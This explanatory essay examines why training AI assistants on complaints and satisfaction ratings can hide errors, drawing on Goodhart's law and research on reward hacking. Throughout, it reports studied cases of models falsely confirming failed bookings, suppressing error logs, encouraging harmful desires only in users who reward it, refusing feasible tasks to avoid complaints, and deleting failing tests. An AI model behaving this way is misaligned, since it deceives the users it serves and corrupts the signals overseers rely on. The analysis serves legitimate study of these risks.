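# Optimizing AI systems on complaints and satisfaction ratings: why fewer complaints need not mean fewer errors

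## Complaints, satisfaction ratings and how AI systems are tuned on them

Companies that run AI assistants collect their users' reactions, and many use them to decide which version of a system to keep or how to train the next one. Suppose a customer asks an assistant to book a flight, and the booking tool returns an error the customer cannot see. The assistant can admit the failure, which tends to earn a thumbs-down, or it can falsely report a successful booking, which earns a thumbs-up because the customer does not learn of the failure until reaching the airport. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) simulated a version of this case in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* to see what a model would learn.

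The customer's rating in this example does not reflect the customer's interest, so it helps to define some terms. An *error* is an output or action that is wrong or harms the user's interests, whether or not anyone notices. The false confirmation is therefore an error from the moment the assistant sends it. A *complaint* is any negative signal that a user sends, such as a thumbs-down, an angry follow-up, a formal complaint, or a request to speak to a human. A *satisfaction rating* is a user's score for an interaction, and companies usually ask for it at the end, before the user knows how things turned out. *Escalation* is the transfer of a case from an automated system to a human. A request for a human is not itself an escalation, since the system may ignore it.

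Few companies could afford to count errors directly by having someone check millions of conversations against the facts. Complaints and ratings come in without that work, so companies use them as a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for the actual goal. This often works well enough, but problems begin when companies tune their systems to improve the proxy.

### Goodhart's law

The classic statement of that difficulty comes from monetary policy. Around 1970, Charles Goodhart and his colleagues at the Bank of England found what looked like a stable relation between the amount of money people held, their incomes and interest rates. Goodhart (1997) recalls in *Whither Now?* that the Bank used this result as one argument for scrapping its direct controls on bank lending, since interest rates alone could control the money supply if the relation held. The relation broke down within a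 couple of years. Critics blamed lax policy, but Goodhart puts much of the blame on the change of regime. Banks were now free to compete, and they bid so hard for deposits that some borrowers could arguably profit by borrowing money and depositing it again, which increased the total that the Bank was watching.

Goodhart's account is relevant to complaint counts because the measure that became unreliable was the one the Bank had chosen as its main indicator. The Bank had chosen a broad measure of money, while a narrower measure that it had not chosen remained reliable. Goodhart saw that in most developed countries in those years, the relation that failed worst was almost always the one for the central bank's preferred indicator. He turned this observation into a joking footnote for a conference at the Reserve Bank of Australia in 1975. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and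 Garrabrant, 2018) gives the original wording, that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...".

The best-known version of Goodhart's law came two decades later, from a dispute over the auditing of universities. Hoskin (1996) wrote in *The 'awful idea of accountability'* that "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern reworded this in *'Improving ratings'* (1997) as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her sentence is more memorable than Goodhart's but also more sweeping, because he described only a tendency. The weaker claim is safer, so *Goodhart's law* here means the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its goal once it becomes a target. How strong the tendency is and how quickly it sets in depend on the case.

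### How a model learns from a score

A chat assistant starts as a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Developers then adjust it to behave usefully. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company does this for ChatGPT. It first trains the model to imitate good answers, some from people and some from other models, and then applies *reinforcement learning*.

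In one round of reinforcement learning, the developer gives the model a prompt, such as a customer's request to change a flight, and the model writes responses. Some procedure scores each response, and that score is the *reward signal*. An algorithm then slightly adjusts the numbers inside the model to make responses like the high-scoring ones more likely and responses like the low-scoring ones less likely. The developer repeats this over many prompts. Whether a response is true or good for the customer affects the training only through its score.

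In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), the scores used in training are based on human judgement. Paid raters typically compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Raters can't judge every response in a full training run, so the developer trains a second model to predict their choices and uses its predictions as the scores. Even with careful raters, the score is therefore an estimate of someone's opinion of a response rather than a measure of whether the response is correct.

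A user's thumbs-down rates a single response rather than comparing two, and it comes from someone who has a stake in the answer but no instructions on how to judge it. Williams and colleagues note that RLHF in its usual form cannot use such data directly. They instead used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which needs only a label of good or bad on each conversation. They collected conversations between the current model and simulated users, trained the model on the users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and repeated the process with the updated model.

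Developers seldom rely on one score. OpenAI asks whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they fit its published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, rewarded one of its coding models for brevity and elegance as well as for success, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. In the simplest arrangement the developer multiplies each signal by a weight and adds up the results:

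R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

Each r is one signal's score for a response, and each w sets how much that signal counts. The weights matter most when the signals disagree. In the failed booking example, with invented numbers, there are two signals that run from 0 to 1: the user's rating, with weight w, and an accuracy check, with weight 1 − w. The honest reply scores 1 on accuracy and 0.2 with the user, for a total of 1 − 0.8w. The false confirmation scores 0 on accuracy and 0.9 with the user, for a total of 0.9w. Training favours the false confirmation once w exceeds about 0.59. If users gave the honest reply 0.6 instead, the threshold would rise to about 0.77.

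A developer could manage this problem by keeping the weight on user ratings low, but only if the accuracy check catches the lie, as the calculation assumes. If the check covers only the text of the chat and not the booking tool's record, both replies may score 1 on accuracy, and the false one then scores higher overall at any weight on ratings above zero. Adding a signal also dilutes the ones already in the mix. In an early explanation, OpenAI attributed the flattering GPT-4o update that it withdrew in April 2025 to this kind of dilution.

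### Watching, choosing and training

Companies can use a thumbs-down in three ways. The mildest is monitoring, in which staff track complaints over time about a system already in service and investigate any jump. The second is the *A/B test*, in which a company gives different versions to different groups of users and compares the results. OpenAI runs such tests on candidate models with a small number of users before a release, and it looks at thumbs ratings, preferences between answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. The third is training, in which users' reactions become a reward signal.

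These uses differ in their *optimization pressure*, which one can think of as how many alternatives a process searches through and how strictly it keeps whatever scores best. Monitoring alone involves no search, and an A/B test chooses from a handful of versions. If the scores of possible versions follow a bell curve, the better of two will score, on average, about 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, the best of ten about 1.54, and the best of a thousand about 3.24. Training goes beyond any fixed list of candidates, because each update changes the model and the next round of search starts from the changed model.

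An AI system can score highly because its answers are better or because something else raises its ratings, and selecting systems by score favors both equally. Manheim and Garrabrant describe over-optimization as using a metric to the point where further use achieves nothing or does harm. A company that makes only a limited search for higher-scoring systems may never reach that point and may get a somewhat better product. A stronger search is more likely to find whatever raises ratings without improving answers, if any such thing exists.

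The ordering is only a rule of thumb, though, and people's choices can change it. Running a hundred A/B tests in a row, and picking each winner by its thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, is a slow kind of training. A writer who tries a dozen wordings of the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that a company places ahead of every conversation, and keeps the one with the fewest complaints is also optimizing by hand. Changing the system prompt can have large effects. OpenAI reduced much of the trouble with GPT-4o this way, before it had finished restoring the old model. Managers have even more ways to influence the results, because they approve launches, set staff bonuses, and decide how many clicks it takes to reach a human.

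Companies also decide what counts as a complaint. In *Goodhart's Law and the Gaming of UK Public Spending Numbers*, Hood and Piotrowska drew on more than a hundred interviews and three case studies to show how British officials moved spending from unwelcome categories into welcome ones, a practice that stops short of outright fabrication. A support manager who logs an angry call as a "query" would be doing something similar, though the paper's evidence concerns budgets, not customer service. Hood and Piotrowska also point out that once people have a reason to report a number as high or low, its values from before and after that date are no longer comparable, because any change mixes a real movement with the effect of the incentive. A complaint count that falls after a company ties bonuses to it has this problem, even if the AI system has not changed.

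### Which companies use these signals, and why

OpenAI has said that its April 2025 update to GPT-4o used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an additional reward signal. As of late 2026, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, if a user who has opted out of training rates a response with a thumbs up or down, the company may train on the entire conversation. If users have not opted out, their chats can be used for training even without a rating. Organizations that build on OpenAI's models share feedback from its developer test page only if an account owner turns sharing on.

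Anthropic, which makes the Claude assistant, has a similar rule. In *Is my data used for training*, the company tells users that it may train on chats they send in through the thumbs buttons, and that it stores each one for up to five years. Neither company's rule makes clear whether the thumb itself becomes a score. A developer can learn from a rated conversation in other ways, such as having staff write a better answer for the model to imitate, or turning the conversation into a test for later models. But ratings do help determine which conversations the companies may train on, because a rating lets them train on a chat even if the user has opted out.

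Of the three companies, Cursor describes the practice most explicitly. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a loop in which the company releases a version of Composer, its coding model, to customers, converts their responses into reward signals, updates the model, tests it and releases the new version, as often as every five hours. Three companies are too few to show how common the practice is, and others may do the same without publishing it. Williams and colleagues observe that recommender systems, which choose the videos or products people see, have long been trained on user behaviour in this way, and they expect similar commercial incentives to shape language models.

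The most obvious of those incentives is cost, because paid raters are expensive and users rate for free, all day, in every language the product supports. Volume is another. Jackson and colleagues start from the ten- to hundredfold growth in the use of coding models and ask how to extract a training signal from trillions of *tokens*, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

They also give a good technical reason for training on real customers. Coding models are usually trained in simulated environments, where developers can imitate a computer fairly accurately but its user only poorly. Training on real customers removes that mismatch. Customers can also notice failures that no test-writer thought of, and OpenAI likewise holds that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A company that ignored such reports would lose some of the best evidence it has about its product.

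Williams and colleagues point out that optimizing for satisfaction also fits a provider's commercial interests, because happier users tend to use the product more, and that feedback from individuals could let the product adapt to each person's tastes. Companies therefore have a reason to want higher ratings that does not depend on accuracy. A customer who leaves the chat satisfied is more likely to come back even if the flight booking failed, at least until they discover the failure.

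## Why complaint counts can fall while errors rise

An error reaches a company's complaint log only if the user notices it, holds the system responsible, and takes the trouble to tell the company. Felstiner, Abel and Sarat (1980), in *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes*, called the equivalent steps in legal disputes naming, blaming and claiming. They argued that most injuries drop out early, because people do not see them as injuries, do not find anyone at fault, or complain to friends instead of to whoever was responsible. One of their examples is a town downwind of a nuclear test site, where some residents have cancer from the radiation and do not know it. A count of lawsuits would miss those residents.

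The same chain gives a simple model of complaints about an AI system:

C = N × e × p × v + U × q

C is the number of complaints. N is the number of interactions and e is the error rate, so N × e is the number of errors. A user notices an error and blames the system for it with probability p, and then reports it with probability v. The product p × v is the *reporting rate*, the share of errors that lead to a complaint. The rest of the formula covers complaints about correct answers. U is the number of correct but unwelcome answers, such as a refusal to refund a non-refundable ticket, and q is the chance that a user complains about one.

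Because N, e, p and v multiply, a 10% drop in any one of them reduces complaints about errors by 10%. The same fall in complaints could mean that the system makes fewer errors or that users catch fewer of them.

City governments face the same problem when they rely on residents to report fallen trees and potholes. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022) proved in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* that with only one report per incident, nobody can separate how often incidents happen from how readily people report them. *A Bayesian Spatial Model to Correct Under-Reporting in Urban Crowdsourcing* (2023) starts from the same difficulty with flooded streets in New York, where, without further assumptions, an unreported flood looks just like a flood that never happened.

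Liu and colleagues got around this by using duplicate reports. Once one resident has reported a fallen tree, the city knows the tree is down, so the rate of further reports shows how readily people in that area report problems. Residents of downtown Manhattan reported similar incidents at about three times the rate of Queens residents. This method would be hard to apply to a chat assistant, because usually only one person sees a failed flight booking.

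### Two systems compared

In this invented example, a company's old system makes 1,000 errors in 10,000 interactions. Users notice half of the errors and report a fifth of those they notice. The company is choosing between two replacements based only on complaints.

| | Old system | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in 10,000 interactions | 1,000 | 500 | 1,500 |
| Share of errors that users notice | 50% | 50% | 15% |
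| Errors that users notice | 500 | 250 | 225 |
| Complaints (a fifth of those noticed) | 100 | 50 | 45 |
| Errors that nobody notices | 500 | 250 | 1,275 |

System B receives five fewer complaints than System A, although it makes three times as many errors and about five times as many go unnoticed. It would receive fewer complaints as long as users noticed fewer than one in six of its errors. More generally, if errors rise by half, complaints still fall whenever the share of errors that users report drops by more than a third.

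The fall in noticing from 50% to 15% is a deliberately steep example, but smaller falls do happen. In experiments reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), training on human approval raised people's approval of a model's programs by 14.3 percentage points while barely making the programs more correct. The evaluators' error rate on those programs rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. That error rate is not the same as 1 − p, but the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted also rose substantially. Customers may notice fewer errors than these evaluators did, because the evaluators' job was to judge the output, and a customer who wants a flight is mostly thinking about the flight.

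Users can notice fewer errors even when the system says nothing false about its work. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed experiments on whether people catch AI errors, and they separate being suspicious of an answer from checking it and from relying on it. In one experiment, adding explanations made people rate answers more highly, ask fewer follow-up questions and rely more on wrong answers. In another, people enjoyed searching with a language model more than with a conventional search tool, even when the model led them to less accurate decisions. Warnings are not an easy remedy, since a standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how far medical students followed its diagnostic advice.

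The model also treats all errors as equally visible, but some are harder to notice than others. Suppose that half of the old system's 1,000 errors are obvious, so that users notice 90% of them, and half are subtle, so that users notice 10%. Users still notice 500 in all and make 100 complaints. A team then reads the complaints and fixes every obvious error. The system makes half as many errors as before, but complaints drop by 90%, to 10. If the subtle errors later double, the system is back to 1,000 errors with only 20 complaints. The team fixed the kind of error users reported, without trying to hide any, and the remaining errors were the kind users rarely notice.

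### How often people report what they notice

The invented figure of one report for every five noticed errors is lower than the best-known survey of shoppers suggests, and probably too high for thumbs buttons. Best and Andreasen's *Consumer Response to Unsatisfactory Purchases* (1977) reports an early 1975 telephone survey of 2,419 people in 34 American cities about 34 common products and services. Households that noticed a problem did nothing about it in 60.3% of cases, complained to the seller in 30.7%, and in 6.4% just changed brands, shops or habits. These figures bear only on v. The survey left out defects that buyers could hardly detect, such as unnecessary surgery or cars that protect their passengers badly in a crash.

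How readily people complained depended a lot on the problem. Leaving aside problems that were only about price, buyers complained to someone about 71.9% of their problems with dentures and hearing aids, but only 14.3% of their problems with cosmetics. Among problems they mentioned without prompting, they complained about 66.1% of plain faults, such as a broken item or a wrong bill, but only 42.2% of matters of judgment, such as poor design. Plain faults are therefore overrepresented at this step, as they are at the noticing step.

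*Complaint as a Problem Solving Mechanism* (1978) criticized the survey because its interviewers came from an activist consumer group, had little training, and probed so heavily that they seemed to have magnified very minor defects. People rarely complain about minor defects, so the probing probably made consumers look more passive than they were. But it does not explain the whole gap, since only 52% of the non-price problems that people raised before any probing led to a complaint.

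Thumbs buttons capture only a small share of users' displeasure. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, studied nine weeks of use of a coding assistant inside Google, covering 372 developers and about 36,000 turns. The developers clicked a thumb, up or down, on about 200 turns, or 0.6%. Software that classified the tone of their messages found about 7% of turns, roughly 2,500, to be negative. Even if every click had been a thumbs-down on one of those turns, the buttons would have recorded less than a tenth of the displeasure in the messages. The classifier is imperfect (it matched human judges on 85% of the negative messages), but its errors are too few to close a gap of this size. An angry follow-up is also a complaint, so v is much smaller for a company that counts only thumbs-downs than for one that reads the messages.

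Users who rate conversations are also not a random sample. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which analyses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from Anthropic's Claude, cautions that users may be more likely to rate conversations that went notably well or notably badly. If so, a modest error in an otherwise useful answer is least likely to show up in the ratings.

### Complaints about correct answers

Some of the largest reductions can be in complaints about correct answers. Nam and colleagues point out that a user may be frustrated by a correct response and satisfied by a subtly wrong one. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the old system also gives 600 correct but unwelcome answers and 30% of them get a thumbs-down. That adds 180 complaints to the 100 about errors, for a total of 280.

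Now suppose a new version tells those 600 users what they hoped to hear, so all 600 answers become errors. If users notice 10% of these new errors and report a fifth of those, they file 12 complaints instead of 180. Total complaints fall by 60%, from 280 to 112, while errors rise by 60%, from 1,000 to 1,600. A version that halved the old errors and kept giving the unwelcome answers would get 230 complaints, so a company choosing by complaint count would pick the version that tells users what they hope to hear.

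Even if all 600 users noticed that their answer was false and a fifth of them reported it, there would be 120 complaints, still fewer than 180. Giving in lowers complaints whenever p × v for the new errors is below q, as is likely. A user who receives an unwelcome answer is annoyed right away, while the thumbs-down button is on the screen. A user who receives a pleasant false answer finds out later, if at all, and has to go back to the chat to complain.

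The consequences may then appear somewhere the company does not count as feedback, such as a tribunal. Blanchard and colleagues cite *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the correct information was available elsewhere on its website.

### Ways to lower complaints

A company or training process can reduce complaints in at least six ways, only one of which involves making fewer errors. An airline's assistant can serve as the example for all six.

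- Fixing errors. The assistant used to mix up the day and the month in customers' dates. It now confirms the date before it books. The error rate e falls.
- Pleasing the user. A customer asks for a refund on a ticket that the airline's rules do not allow it to refund. The assistant promises the refund. An unwelcome answer disappears from U and an error takes its place.
- Concealing the error. The booking tool fails and the assistant confirms the flight anyway. The customer has nothing to notice yet, so p falls.
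- Avoiding risky tasks. A customer needs to rebook a trip that involves three airlines. The assistant could do it, with some risk of a mistake, but replies that it handles only simple bookings. The needless refusal harms the customer and is therefore an error, but a customer who believes the reply has little reason to complain.
- Obstructing the complaint channel. The airline moves the link for reaching a person from the chat window to the bottom of a help page. Customers notice as many errors as before, and v falls.
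- Steering towards users who do not complain. The airline sends customers who have complained before to its human staff and leaves everyone else with the assistant. Average p and v fall for the assistant, which has not changed at all.

An assistant is sometimes right to avoid a task. If it is bad at rebooking complicated trips, it should pass them on, and complaints would then fall because customers were better served. Whether avoidance is a fault depends on whether the assistant, or whoever takes over, could have helped.

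Training can lead a model to use several of these routes at once. In the simulated booking conversations that Williams and colleagues ran, the model learned to report failed bookings as successful, which is concealment. It also learned to carry on as if it had never used the booking tool, for instance by asking the customer for more details. In other conversations it suggested that the weather in New York might make the trip a bad idea, and a customer who decides not to travel will not complain about a missing ticket.

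A model can also learn on its own to treat users differently. In another simulation by the same group, users told a chatbot about problems such as drug use, and as few as 2% of them would reward it for encouraging a harmful desire. The trained model encouraged those users' harmful desires and behaved properly with the others. Language models played the users in these experiments, so the results show what training can produce, not how common such users are.

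Some groups of customers also seem to report fewer of the problems they have. Best and Andreasen found that households with the lowest social status reported problems with 15.8% of the types of purchase they had made, against 21.6% for those with the highest. They thought this was more likely because poorer households expected shoddy products or felt powerless to object than because they bought better goods. An assistant serving mostly such customers would probably get fewer complaints for the same errors. Complaints can also fall because frustrated users quit, even if no errors have been fixed. In the Google data, developers who wrote more negative messages in the early weeks were somewhat less likely to use the assistant later, although the correlation was only 0.15.

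### Sycophancy, reward hacking, deception and false figures

The hazard is that a push to lower complaints succeeds without lowering errors, or while raising them. It overlaps with several better-known problems.

*Sycophancy* means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. It can lower complaints by pleasing users, but a system can also lower them without flattery, for example by falsely confirming a booking. A company that runs a sycophancy test might therefore wrongly think it has checked for the whole problem. When Williams and colleagues gave their trained models standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, the scores often barely differed from those of the original model, even though the models had learned to lie or to encourage drug use.

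*Reward hacking* is a broader category. It means raising the reward signal in a way the designers did not want, and the signal need not involve users. For example, a coding model might earn its reward by deleting a failing test. Strictly, the term applies only where a model learns from a reward signal. It does not cover an airline that hides the link to its staff, although this produces the same gap between complaints and errors.

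Whether this hazard involves deception depends on how it arises and how deception is defined. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) follows Park and colleagues in defining deception as the "systematic inducement of false beliefs" in pursuit of something other than the truth. Its main example is an assistant that installs software for a user and can keep error messages out of the log the user reads. If the user takes a clean log as a good sign, training rewards the assistant for hiding errors. Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*. The assistant leads the user to overrate its work more than the policy that best serves the user would, and it scores better as a result.

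They also define *overjustification*, a failure that can occur without the user believing anything false. The assistant gives up some performance to avoid being underrated. They compare it to a doctoral student who spends the whole of a weekly one-hour meeting with an advisor proving that last week's work was done, which leaves no time to plan the next step. Similarly, an assistant might avoid a few thumbs-downs by burying a simple answer under proof of its diligence. Everything it writes is true, but the user is worse off because the answer is harder to find.

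Some researchers also require an intention to deceive, which is hard to establish for current models. Williams and colleagues had their models write out their reasoning before answering, and the reasoning nearly always presented the harmful advice as good for the user. Written reasoning may not reflect the process that produced the answer, so they drew no firm conclusion about intent. The company has a problem whether or not the model intended to deceive, because a customer with a false confirmation still misses the flight.

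System B really did receive 45 complaints, so this hazard differs from staff falsifying the figures. An auditor who checked every entry in its complaint log would find nothing wrong. To find its extra errors, someone would have to examine conversations that nobody complained about. The relabelling that Hood and Piotrowska documented in British budgets falls somewhere between falsification and System B's case.

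### An assistant that apologizes well

One case is harder to classify. Suppose an assistant makes as many errors as the old system and users notice just as many, but the assistant admits each error so graciously that most users forgive it. Bolkan and Daly, in *Organizational Responses to Consumer Complaints*, report their earlier finding that a company's excuses, justifications and apologies soften consumers' complaints, and that it matters whether the message is believable and considerate and whether the company accepts responsibility.

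If the apologies reduce the share of noticed errors that users report from 20% to 5%, the 1,000 errors produce 25 complaints, half as many as System A gets with 500 errors. Ranking the systems by complaint count would therefore favor the apologetic assistant, even though it makes twice as many errors.

An accurate apology for a failed booking is far better for the customer than concealment, and it involves no deception. The customer knows that the booking failed and can make another one, and if the apology comes with a new booking, much of the harm is gone. Part of the fall in complaints then reflects a real benefit to the customer.

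I would still count it as an instance of the hazard if the company uses complaints to measure errors. Each customer forgives one mistake and cannot know that the assistant has apologized to hundreds of others for the same one. Only the company could see the pattern, but it has chosen a measure that drops as the apologies improve. It could easily avoid this by logging every error the assistant admits, whether or not the user complains. But rewarding the assistant for having few errors in the log would give it a reason to stop admitting them.

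## The argument that optimizing on complaints hides errors, and its objections

The argument has four premises.

1. Complaints and satisfaction ratings depend on what users perceive, not only on what happened.
2. Tuning a system to lower complaints favours any available behaviour that lowers them.
3. In some tasks, hiding an error or smoothing it over is easier than removing it.
4. The other signals that the company uses do not catch the hidden errors.

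If all four premises are true of a system, its errors persist or grow while complaints fall, and the complaints can no longer be used to find the errors. Each of the main objections is to a different premise, and some are stronger than others.

### Users rate what they can see

Most theory of RLHF assumes that the rater sees everything the system did. Lang and colleagues instead model a rater who sees only a log, considers which events could have produced it, and rates the log by the average value of those possibilities, weighted by how likely each one seems. They prove that, with enough such ratings, training favours the system that the rater estimates has the highest value, which may not be the system with the highest real value.

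Their software installation example shows how complaints can fall without errors falling. The assistant has to install a driver for a graphics card and then CUDA, a toolkit for running calculations on the card. A working driver is worth 1 point to the user, a working CUDA is worth another 10, and a failed attempt at CUDA takes away 5. The assistant can also suppress the error messages from the CUDA installation. A hidden failure takes away 5 + r points, where r is how much the user minds the hiding. The table uses r = 1 and assumes that the CUDA installation succeeds half the time, and that a rater who sees no mention of CUDA in the log thinks it equally likely that the assistant hid a failure or never tried.

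| After installing the driver, the assistant | Real value | Rater's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| stops | 1 | −2 |
| installs CUDA and logs any errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| installs CUDA and suppresses any errors | 3 | 4.5 |

The user does best when the assistant logs its errors, but training on the ratings teaches it to hide them. The rater scores a visible failure at −5. A log that shows no errors gets −3, because the rater thinks it equally likely that the assistant hid a failure, worth −6, or left the system untouched, worth 0.

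Lang and colleagues call the gap between the rater's estimate and reality the *overestimation error*. It is 1.5 points for the assistant that suppresses its errors and zero for the one that logs them. Since the rater also values the suppressing assistant more highly, that assistant shows the deceptive inflation described earlier.

A silent log is rated above a visible failure as long as the rater thinks the probability of a hidden failure is below 5/(5 + r), where r is the user's penalty for hiding in itself. With r = 1 the threshold is 83%. With r = 0, hiding is rated higher unless the rater is certain that a failure was hidden. When Lang and colleagues simulated the training with different penalties and levels of suspicion, the assistant's behaviour switched exactly where the formula predicted.

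A very suspicious rater can also lead training astray. Suppose that CUDA installs successfully only one time in ten and the rater is 90% sure that a silent log hides a failure. The assistant should stop after installing the driver, which is worth 1 point, because trying CUDA openly is worth −2.5 on average. But the rater values the short log from stopping there at −4.4. Training therefore produces an assistant that openly attempts an installation that will probably fail, just to show that it is hiding nothing, which is called overjustification. This reduces the rater's underestimation of the assistant's work from 5.4 points to zero, but the user loses 3.5 points. Lang and colleagues prove that if no system is both the best and the best-rated, the best-rated one must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof assumes that events fully determine what the log contains.

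One objection is that real users are harder to fool than simulated ones. The rater in this example has fixed beliefs, and language models played the customers in the booking experiment by Williams and colleagues. A real customer who misses a flight warns friends and trusts the next confirmation less. Lang and colleagues' mathematics partly supports this objection. If raters knew exactly how a system behaves and reasoned perfectly about it, their estimates would be right on average and the problem would disappear.

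Customers are far from that, though. Each one sees only a few conversations, and those who rate a chat when it ends do so before they miss the flight. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* also used real people as evaluators, and they accepted more wrong programs after RLHF. The objection is a good reason not to treat the rate of deception in a simulation as a forecast for a real product, but it barely weakens the premise, which requires only that users sometimes miss errors.

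### Four ways that pressure on complaints can go wrong

The second premise is about what happens when a company tries to lower its complaint count. *Embedded Agency* (2019) restates the four mechanisms that Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish behind Goodhart's law, and each can apply to complaints.

*Regressional* Goodhart arises because the proxy and the goal are imperfectly correlated. Complaint counts depend partly on chance, such as which customers happened to write in that week, so the version with the fewest complaints is likely to have been lucky. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out the size of this effect when quality and luck both follow bell curves. If luck accounts for half of the variation between versions, one that gets 40 fewer complaints than average is really only about 20 better. The company still gains, though less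 than it expected, so if this were the only effect, more selection would always help.

*Extremal* Goodhart is worse, because the relation between proxy and goal changes once optimization leaves the ordinary range. Among versions that all report failures honestly, fewer complaints usually mean fewer errors. But a long enough search may reach a version that reports success even when it fails, and then fewer complaints go with more errors.

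*Causal* Goodhart occurs when acting on the proxy does not affect the goal. Errors cause complaints, so the two rise and fall together, but moving the complaint link to a help page reduces complaints without reducing errors.

In *adversarial* Goodhart, someone games the measure, such as a manager who relabels complaints as queries. A model could also game it, and the simulated chatbot that behaved badly only with users who would reward it comes close to doing so. Gao and colleagues thought their 2022 models were too weak for such strategies and warned that their results might not hold once models could manipulate the proxy.

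### When a proxy is safe to optimize

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a company could optimize a proxy with no risk of making things worse. They call a proxy *hackable* if one possible behavior of the system can score higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true goal. Systems A and B from the previous section are such a pair, since B has fewer complaints than A but three times the errors.

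In one published example, a robot cleans three rooms, each worth 1 point to its owner. If the owner rewards it for the attic and the bedroom but forgets the kitchen, the reward is a safe proxy, because it never ranks a worse result above a better one. If the owner rewards it only for the attic, the proxy ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer. Leaving things out of a proxy is safe if together they matter no more than any one thing left in. For complaints, this would mean that all the errors users miss, taken together, matter no more than the smallest error they notice. That might hold for an assistant whose unnoticed errors are typing mistakes, but not for one that sometimes fails to book a flight without the user noticing.

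The general result is more pessimistic. Skalse and colleagues prove that if a system can behave in any way at all, including by choosing at random with any probabilities, a proxy is safe only if it ranks all behaviour exactly as the true goal does or gives everything the same score. The expected score of a way of behaving is a weighted sum of how often it leads to each situation, so we can picture every way of behaving as a point on a map and each measure as a slope across the map. Unless the two slopes point the same way or one is flat, some step goes up one and down the other. This is true even among behaviours that already score close to the maximum on the proxy.

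If a company chooses from a finite list of versions, some useful safe proxy always exists, but nothing guarantees that the complaint count is one. Skalse and colleagues also acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict and that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". The definition counts pairs of versions that would almost never arise in training, such as a pair in which a dishwashing robot scores badly on dishes because it is solving climate change.

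*Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a more practical test, which starts from a proxy that tracks the goal for the system already in use and checks whether optimizing the proxy can break that correlation. According to *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), this definition counts a proxy as hackable only if the system that maximizes it does worse on the true goal than the system in use. A company can at least ask whether this would happen with complaints. In the invented example, a company that replaced its old system with System B would have more errors than before, so complaints fail this more lenient test too.

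Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) reached a related conclusion about employees three decades earlier in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. In their model, a worker divides attention among several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure well. Extra pay for one task draws attention away from the others. They show that the best contract can be a fixed wage that ignores measured performance, even when the employer has good objective measures and workers respond strongly to incentive pay. One of their cases is paying teachers by test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity and writing to focus on what the tests covered, and in 1989 a teacher in South Carolina was caught giving her classes the answers.

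More generally, they find that the case for rewarding one task weakens as the competing tasks become harder to measure. For an assistant, the measured task is leaving the customer content at the end of the chat, and the poorly measured one is getting the booking right. Giving ratings no weight in training would correspond to paying a fixed wage. The comparison is loose because an AI model does not need a wage or avoid risk, but the trade-off exists wherever an assistant has limited time or computation for each customer.

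### What happens as the pressure increases

Gao and colleagues measured the effect of optimizing too hard against a proxy. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a large model in place of human raters and treated its scores as the gold standard. They trained smaller proxy models to imitate its preferences, then optimized a language model against them. As optimization increased, the gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept improving.

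They fitted a formula to the gold score for each of two methods. One was *best-of-n* sampling, in which the system writes n answers and returns the one that the proxy scores highest, and the other was reinforcement learning:

Best-of-n: R = d(a − bd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b log d)

R is the gain in the gold score, d measures how far the system's answers have moved from those of the starting model, and a and b depend on the set-up, including the size of the proxy model. After peaking, the gain returns to zero at twice its peak distance for best-of-n and at about 2.7 times its peak distance for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it still fitted at n = 60,000. Larger proxy models and more training data reduced the damage.

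These curves describe only the part of the complaint problem that comes from a proxy copying the gold standard imperfectly. A customer's rating can also be wrong about the booking, even if a company copies it perfectly. Gao and colleagues list this gap between what raters mark as good and what they really want as the main limitation of their work.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) studies an idealized form of training in which the chance of each possible response is multiplied by e^(βr), where r is the response's reward and β is the strength of the optimization. The chances are then rescaled to add up to one. Suppose a model agrees with a user's false belief in 20% of its replies, and that agreeing gets a reward of 1 and correcting gets 0. The share of agreeing replies rises to about 22% at β = 0.1 and to 40% at β = 1. When β is small, this share rises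 if the starting model's agreeing replies get a higher average reward than its correcting ones, and falls if they get a lower one.

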